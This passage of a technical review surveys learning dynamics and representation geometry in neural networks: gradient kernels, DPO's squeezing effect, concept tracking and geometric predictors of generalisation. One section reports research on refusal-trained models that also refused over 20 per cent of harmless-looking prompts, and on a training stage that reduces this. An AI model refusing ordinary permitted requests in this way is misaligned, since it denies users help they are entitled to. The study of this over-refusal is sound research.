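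| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 35% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Fine-tuning can affect layers differently. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) examined a 3-billion-weight Llama model that was deliberately overfitted during fine-tuning. Its representations occupied fewer dimensions than before in almost all layers, but about 36 more in the last one.

### How one response affects another

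Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, adapted the one-step formula for the effect of training on one input to language models. If x is the trained input, x′ another input and π the model's predicted probabilities, then

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x).

G is the error signal, the predicted probabilities minus the target. K is the gradient kernel, which here has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The model gives every token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A converts changes in the logits into changes in log-probability, including the effect of the probabilities having to add up to one.

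When a model trains on a whole response, x at each token is the prompt plus the response's earlier tokens. Each token produces one such effect, and the effects add up.

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 examples and regularly measured the probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. The correct answers became steadily more likely. Rephrased versions became slightly more likely at first, because they had a large kernel with the trained answers, and then less likely. This upward effect shrank as the errors shrank, while every gain for the trained answer still took probability from the other responses. Random sequences of words, which share little with normal answers, became less likely from the start.

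The probability of the correct answer to a different training question, however, kept rising even when the model was not asked that question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with facts or phrases it learned for another.

### Pushing down an unlikely answer

DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, which can have the unexpected side effect of raising the most likely answer's score more than any other. Suppose a model chooses between four one-token answers, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 per cent. A training step that makes D less likely adds the step size times each answer's probability to that answer's score, then subtracts the step size from D's score. With a step size of 1, A's score rises by 0.70, B's by 0.20 and C's by 0.09, while D's falls by 0.99.

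| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20.0% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9.0% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

D's probability could fall by at most one percentage point, yet A's rose by ten. Most of that increase came from B and C, which lost probability because their scores rose by less than A's. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If training pushes down A, the most likely answer, instead of D, all the other answers become more likely.

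DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer, which can offset the effect. If both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the changes to all the other scores cancel exactly. In longer answers, the changes stop cancelling after the first token that differs, because the contexts are then different.

In the experiments, DPO kept widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers, even though both became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answers. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. This concentration might explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

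Their remedy, which seems counterintuitive, was to train the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones during supervised fine-tuning, so that the rejected answers were less unlikely when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, this model's answers beat the standard model's in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude. Before DPO, both figures were 47 per cent.

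In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), Zhang, Cai and colleagues applied the same analysis to models that process images and text. Their version of DPO gives a rejected answer less weight if the model already assigns it a low probability. A 72-billion-weight Qwen model trained with their method scored 89.6 on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, compared with 84.9 for standard DPO. The method also changes the supervised stage, but they tested the components separately and found that the weighting was the main source of the improvement.

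### Refusals that spread to harmless prompts

Interference between similar prompts can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse over 90 per cent of harmful prompts. But the models also refused more than 20 per cent of prompts that only looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

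The kernel between harmful and harmless-looking prompts started high and changed little during fine-tuning. Each step that trained the model to refuse a harmful prompt therefore also made it more likely to refuse the harmless-looking ones.

Lu and colleagues added a training stage before the refusals. It draws together the hidden representations of prompts from the same group and separates those of harmful and harmless-looking prompts, while the later layers stay frozen. They prove that, under several simplifying assumptions, this lowers an upper limit on the kernel between the two groups. If h and h′ are the two prompts' hidden vectors, the limit is approximately

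c · h′ᵀ Q h,

where c is a constant and Q is a matrix that gives some directions more weight than others. Reducing this weighted similarity leaves less room for a refusal learned on one prompt to affect the other.

The extra stage reduced unnecessary refusals and largely preserved the models' safety and general abilities. One of the five over-refusal tests used the same source of 250 harmless-looking prompts as the extra stage, so the other four are better evidence that the separation extends to new prompts.

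Ren and Sutherland found that training on one response clearly affects others, and Lu and colleagues found large kernel values between different prompts. These results conflict with Li and colleagues' suggestion that the expansion during supervised fine-tuning reflects lazy training with a nearly diagonal kernel, in which each example affects mainly itself. A rise in effective rank alone doesn't show that examples have stopped interacting.

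### Why whole-layer measures miss pairs

Effective rank can stay the same while inputs exchange places. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents four contexts, A, B, C and D, as the corners of a rectangle. If training then swaps B and C, the four points are still the same, so the effective rank doesn't change.

| Context | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| B | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) |
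| C | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| D | (−2, −1) | (−2, −1) |

The variance along each direction hasn't changed, so Li and colleagues' effective rank is still 1.65, and α is the same too. But the distance from A to B has grown from 2 to 4, and the distance from A to C has shrunk from 4 to 2. This change may be harmful if A and B have the same next token, or useful if A and C do, but neither measure can distinguish these cases.

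The result also depends on the inputs researchers choose. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a language model that learned to predict time series, such as measurements taken at regular intervals. Its effective rank fell moderately for time series but dropped from about 165 to 25 for text, while its predictions of text got worse.

### Tracking individual concepts

Some newer methods follow the representation of one concept at a time. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained a separate network to find features shared by several Pythia checkpoints. Early features responded to particular tokens or fragments, while later ones responded to broader groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This change continued after accuracy levelled off.

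Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured when the training loss acts on a concept. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read a concept, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a hidden layer. They then calculated how much of the loss gradient at that layer lay along the small set of directions defined by the probe's weights.

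Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and the concept uses 10 of them. Ten random directions would capture 1 per cent of the squared gradient on average. If the concept's directions capture 4 per cent, four times as much, the score is log₂ 4 = 2. Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a control probe trained on randomly assigned labels and call the result Concept Energy.

One study tracked 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. For 11 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the concept's probe improved most steeply. For parts of speech and other grammatical or semantic categories, the peak mostly fell between steps 64 and 1,000. Some concepts had several peaks, although their probes improved steadily. Inputs share the encoder's weights, so a representation may not move the way its own gradient pushes it.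 The peaks are therefore evidence of pressure on a concept, not of its movement.

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) measures the region that each concept's representations occupy by their average direction, the largest angle between that direction and any one representation, and the range of their lengths. It compares these values between checkpoints.

One experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy on new problems rose from 51.2 to 53.6 per cent. Most of the 18 mathematical concepts tracked in the experiment hardly changed in any measured layer. But for words about minutes, the largest angle in one late layer shrank from about 73 to 66 degrees. Reinforcement learning may therefore compress a few concepts and leave most others largely unchanged, which an average over the whole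 layer would hide.

The regions are only rough descriptions, because one unusual example can set the largest angle. They also overlap heavily. Tang and colleagues tested equal numbers of examples with and without a mathematical concept in a Qwen model of the same size, and only about 61 per cent of the examples inside the concept's region contained the concept.

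## Does representation geometry predict performance?

Geometric measures can predict some kinds of performance, but the direction of the relationship often differs between kinds of networks and tasks. "Performance" can mean accuracy on unseen data, success in fitting the training data, or stability, which is how little the representations change if training continues. Most of the evidence consists of correlations across trained networks. A few researchers have changed the representations directly and measured the effect, which gives stronger evidence if the change affects nothing else that influences performance.

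### Effective dimension and accuracy

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared 52 image classifiers already trained on ImageNet. Its main measure was effective dimension, the participation ratio of the centred representations. Classifiers with a higher effective dimension in the last hidden layer tended to be more accurate. After controlling for the number of weights, the correlation was 0.67 for ImageNet images and 0.75 for CIFAR-10 images.

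More accurate classifiers also compressed more, meaning their effective dimension fell by a larger factor between the first layer and the last (the correlation was −0.71 on ImageNet after controlling for model size). The two results are compatible because a network that goes from 100 dimensions to 20 compresses more than one that goes from 30 to 10, but still ends with more dimensions.

In language models, the first relationship reversed. Yadav fine-tuned eight models to classify sentences as positive or negative, and those with lower effective dimension tended to be more accurate (correlation −0.96). The number of classes may explain the reversal. Under complete neural collapse, the representations of K equally common classes have a participation ratio of K − 1. The table compares this value with the effective dimensions of the most and least accurate models in three of the experiments.

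| Task | Classes, K | K − 1 | Most accurate model | Least accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentences | 2 | 1 | 1.27 | 4.43 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 3 | 2 | 1.89 | 5.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

In each row, the more accurate model is closer to K − 1. Yadav didn't test this explanation, and the models in each row also differ in size and design.

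The study did not measure accuracy for its 15 text-generating models. Instead, it reports a correlation of 0.69 between the change in dimension across the layers and the dimension of the last layer. Some correlation is built in because the change is calculated from the last layer's dimension.

### Adding noise and removing directions

Yadav also tested the effect of adding random noise to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Noise in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 raised the layer's effective dimension from 9.8 to 228.8 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In a DenseNet-121, similar noise lowered accuracy by 75.7 points. Yadav concludes that geometry affects accuracy directly. But higher dimension went with lower accuracy here, the opposite of the pattern across the ImageNet classifiers. Noise also corrupts the information that the output layer uses, which would cause errors even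 if the dimension stayed the same.

The second intervention kept only the strongest directions in the ResNet-18's last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons.

| Directions kept | Change in effective dimension | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | −0.2 | −0.03 |
| 16 | −1.0 | −0.02 |
| 9 | −1.7 | −0.05 |
| 8 | −2.4 | −3.02 |
| 7 | −3.3 | −5.18 |

Accuracy hardly changed until fewer than nine directions remained, and ten evenly arranged classes occupy nine directions. The output layer therefore seems to use very few of the available directions. The experiment provides no evidence that lowering the dimension improves accuracy.

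### Transfer to new classes

Networks that are equally accurate on familiar classes can differ greatly on new ones. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings. All reached over 99 per cent accuracy on the training images and 88 to 95 per cent on test images. The researchers then trained only a new output layer on the classes of CIFAR-100, as in the earlier work on rich training.

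Two measures of the original classes predicted accuracy on the new ones. The theory behind them estimates how many neurons a linear classifier needs to separate P classes:

P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

D and R are the effective dimension and radius of each class's cloud of points, as in the manifold capacity described earlier. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and falls towards 0 as the clouds collapse to points. Low dimension and low utility were each associated with poor transfer. Chou and colleagues suggest that networks with these properties rely on a small set of features too specialised to the original classes.

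They then applied the measures to 20 network designs for which PyTorch, a software library, offers two sets of trained weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. For 14 designs, the measures clearly favoured one set, and they compared both sets on nine other image datasets. The favoured set did better in 92 of the 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 per cent of the time, though that figure seems to cover all 20 designs.

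Always choosing the older weights would have done nearly as well as using the geometric measures, and would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67 per cent). The measures predicted that the older weights would perform better for 13 of the 14 designs. They improved on the simpler rule only for the other design, a wide ResNet, where they correctly predicted that the newer weights would perform better. They were right on only one of nine datasets for the largest vision transformer.

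The measures are also useful only in some cases. When Chou and colleagues kept the same classes but corrupted the images, for example by adding noise, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalise poorly, so the rule applies only to networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

### Concepts that lie too close together

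*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) used the angles between representations to predict which combinations of concepts a language model would get wrong. A model might correctly answer who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, but fail when asked for the birth year of the author of *1984*. The proposed cause is interference. If the vectors for two concepts are nearly perpendicular, a later layer can read one without picking up much of the other. As the angle shrinks, separating them becomes harder, especially if the representations are noisy.

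To calculate a combination's interference score, the researchers add up the absolute cosines of each concept's angles with the others, divide each sum by the number of concepts, and take the largest result. Suppose concepts A, B and C have cosines of 0.1 for A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C. C has the largest sum, 0.8, so the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial commands, such as "jump left twice", made more errors on commands with higher scores. Three larger models also made more errors on two-step questions with higher scores, even though the test included only questions whose separate steps the model could answer. For a 3-billion-weight Llama model, with questions grouped by score, the correlation between a group's score and its accuracy was −0.855. Correlations between group averages are usually stronger than those for individual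 questions.

The method also predicted when a model would fail to recall a fact in another language. Its score compares the representation of the fact in English with the main directions in the model's representations of text in the other language. The score predicted failures better than a simple baseline for every combination of language and model except Chinese on Qwen. Qwen was trained on a lot of Chinese, so it may store facts directly in Chinese rather than combining an English fact with a language.

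The scores use only the separate concepts, but Lu and colleagues chose the layer using a validation set of combined examples. They did not change any angles in a trained model, so some other factor could both make a combination difficult and bring its concepts closer together.

### Agreement between networks

If networks trained on different data develop similar representations, they may have learned something general about the task. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) studied how this agreement, called alignment, relates to accuracy. Two representations are aligned if an input's nearest neighbours in one predict its neighbours in the other.

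They solved the problem for linear networks with one hidden layer, small starting weights and noisy targets. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and S the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the true rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise. Alignment increases with a correlation ρ between the two networks' learned weights:

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

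ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

At α = 1, where the network is just flexible enough to fit every noisy target exactly, ρ is zero and the error on new data is infinite. With more data, alignment rises again.

Umar and Laio report that better alignment does not always come with better generalisation. Networks trained at different signal-to-noise ratios had the same error but different alignment when data was plentiful. With little data, a higher ratio gave better alignment but a larger error. The table reproduces this pattern with the noise variance fixed at 1 and the error beyond the noise calculated from the standard formulas.

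| Examples per dimension, α | Signal-to-noise ratio, S | Correlation, ρ | Error | Error divided by S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.36 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The error in the second row is larger because, when data are scarce, a network fails to learn part of the signal, and that part is larger when the signal is stronger. The error is smaller relative to the signal, so by that measure the networks with better alignment also generalise better for a given amount of data. In linear networks, the disagreement therefore depends on how we measure error.

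In convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, alignment and accuracy mostly moved together. Random labels reduced both, and alignment was lowest near the training set size where error on new images peaked.

A comparison between a linear and a ReLU network is better evidence that representation geometry does not always predict performance. The true rule was linear, so the linear network had a lower error at almost every amount of data. Yet neighbours in the ReLU network's hidden layer predicted neighbours in the linear network's better than the reverse. In the theory, the linear network's hidden layer varies along only one direction, which is all a single-output task requires, so it preserves less information about the inputs.

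### Memorised labels

A network that represents its training classes compactly won't necessarily generalise. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues shuffled some of the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained networks until they memorised the shuffled labels (*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, 2021). In the last layers, images that shared a random label formed clouds with a smaller radius and fewer dimensions, much as correctly labelled classes do.

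The early layers, however, still grouped mislabelled images by what they actually showed at the end of training. Before the network had memorised the labels, it also classified many of these images correctly, although training was pushing it towards the wrong answers.

Stephenson and colleagues explain why random labels have little effect at first. Suppose a hidden neuron responds with 1 to cats and 0 to everything else. If a tenth of all images are cats, its average response is 0.1. Near the start of training, each image labelled "cat" changes the neuron's connection to the "cat" output in proportion to the neuron's response to that image minus this average. A hundred correctly labelled cats contribute 100 × 0.9 = 90. A hundred images labelled "cat" at random include about 10 cats and 90 other images, so they contribute 10 × 0.9 − 90 × 0.1 = 0.

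The researchers then tested where memorisation takes place. They reset only the last convolutional layer to its weights from an earlier epoch, which restored test accuracy to over 90 per cent of the best level reached during training. This shows that the layer's weights matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of radius or dimension, because changing the weights alters many other properties too.

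In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used noisy inputs instead of random labels to make networks memorise. Their artificial data contained 30 patterns divided between two classes. Networks with one hidden layer generalised well after training with moderate noise, but memorised the training examples when heavy noise hid the patterns.

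In the networks that generalised, a neuron's response increased for some patterns of a class and decreased for others, and these patterns differed between neurons. Suppose one neuron responds with 3 to pattern A and 0 to pattern B, and a second neuron does the reverse. If both have the same output weight, A and B give the same output, although their representations, (3, 0) and (0, 3), are 4.24 units apart. Here too, networks can generalise without merging all the inputs of a class.

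Peiffer and colleagues attribute this "winner-take-most" behaviour partly to ReLU. With ReLU, only inputs that activate a neuron contribute to its updates, so the patterns that activate it most often have the most influence. Later in training, difficult examples that resemble the other class dominate the loss and reduce the weaker patterns' responses. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers removed ReLU, used a single hidden neuron or reduced the noise, and accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. Each change also limits what the network can learn in other ways, so these tests don't prove that the behaviour itself improves accuracy.

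### Rank that collapses and recovers

Gowda and Mittal examined whether geometry predicts success in fitting the training data. They trained 4,084 small networks to copy a linear rule from 32 examples and counted a run as successful if its training loss fell below 0.001. They sorted the runs mainly by stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. For example, singular values of 9 and 1 give a stable rank of 82/81, or about 1.01.

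| Stable rank during training | Runs | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Always above 1.5 | 1,746 | 35.1% |
| Fell to 1.5 or below, then recovered | 187 | 82.9% |
| Fell to 1.5 or below and stayed low | 1,045 | 41.0% |
| Stuck at almost exactly one direction | 1,106 | 0.9% |

Of the runs whose rank collapsed and then recovered, 82.89 per cent succeeded, compared with 26.97 per cent of all other runs. However, the labels for collapse and recovery depend on the rank at the final epoch, so they cannot be assigned until training ends. Two runs could be identical until epoch 900 of 1,000, when one regains its rank and its loss falls. Their labels would then differ because of a change that coincided with the success the labels are supposed to predict.

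Gowda and Mittal therefore repeated the analysis for 2,268 runs using only the first quarter of training. Of the 618 runs whose rank had collapsed and begun to recover by then, 35.8 per cent eventually succeeded, compared with 4.9 per cent of the 930 that were still stuck. The early pattern helps predict the outcome, but most runs that had started to recover still failed.

This comparison doesn't control for the networks' settings, such as optimiser and depth, which predict success very well. Predictions from the settings alone ranked a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one 94.6 per cent of the time. Adding the full trajectory, including the final epoch, raised this to 96.6 per cent. It is unclear how much the early trajectory would add.

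Many of the failures were also present from the start. In a repetition with three sets of random starting weights, all 2,846 runs that ended up stuck at one direction were already in that state after one training step. Half the runs in that experiment were set up to start with rank-one weight matrices, and 54 per cent of these got stuck, compared with 29 per cent of those with ordinary starting weights.

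A high rank does not guarantee success. Among 192 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, all 18 whose stable rank stayed above 1.5 failed because their gradients had vanished and they had stopped learning. Another network reached 90.35 per cent accuracy on test images with a stable rank of only 1.05. Its effective rank was above 10, so it still used many weaker directions.

### Direct and indirect paths

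Krishnagopal measured the tortuosity of the path a layer's representations take from their starting state to their final one. Tortuosity is the path's total length divided by the distance between its two ends, so a perfectly direct path has a value of 1. The distance compares the shapes of the clouds of representations and ignores their average position and overall size. Like effective rank, tortuosity doesn't show which inputs moved.

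For a cloud with two fixed perpendicular directions, the distance between variance shares (p₁, p₂) and (q₁, q₂) is

√(2 − 2(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂))).

Suppose the shares start at (0.5, 0.5), change to (0.9, 0.1) and end at (0.7, 0.3). The two steps are 0.46 and 0.26 long, for a total of 0.72. The distance from start to finish is 0.21, so the tortuosity is about 3.5.

Tasks that required combining more factors produced less direct paths. In one experiment, a network received ten random numbers and had to report whether an odd or even number of the first k were positive. After 300 training steps, the average tortuosity was 1.27 for k = 1, 2.88 for k = 2, 3.15 for k = 3 and 5.14 for k = 4. The same pattern appeared in a task with one to three photographs of animals or vehicles. The paths became longer, while the distance between their ends stayed about the same. Measuring less often gives lower tortuosity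 values because it misses some turns, but it didn't change the order of the tasks.

Tortuosity also predicted stability. Krishnagopal trained 120 networks for 180 epochs on four tasks of this kind, then trained them for another 30. Within each task, networks that had taken less direct paths moved more during the extra training. Each additional standard deviation of tortuosity went with 0.87 standard deviations more movement. Networks with higher tortuosity were also more sensitive to small random changes in their weights. The distance between the start and end of the original path predicted neither later movement nor sensitivity.

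These are correlations, and the analysis controlled only for differences between the tasks. A network whose representations are still moving quickly at epoch 180 may have a longer path behind it and also be likely to keep moving. Comparing path length with the speed of movement in the last few epochs would show whether the earlier path adds any predictive information.

Krishnagopal then built an optimiser that penalises weight changes according to how much they move the representations. In a small network, it reduced average tortuosity from 2.66 with Adam to 1.90, at almost the same test accuracy. Plain gradient descent gave 2.08, so much of the difference comes from Adam's unusually indirect paths. The new optimiser needed more steps than Adam, an average of 66 compared with 47. The experiment shows that training can follow a more direct path, but it didn't test whether the resulting representations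 were more stable.
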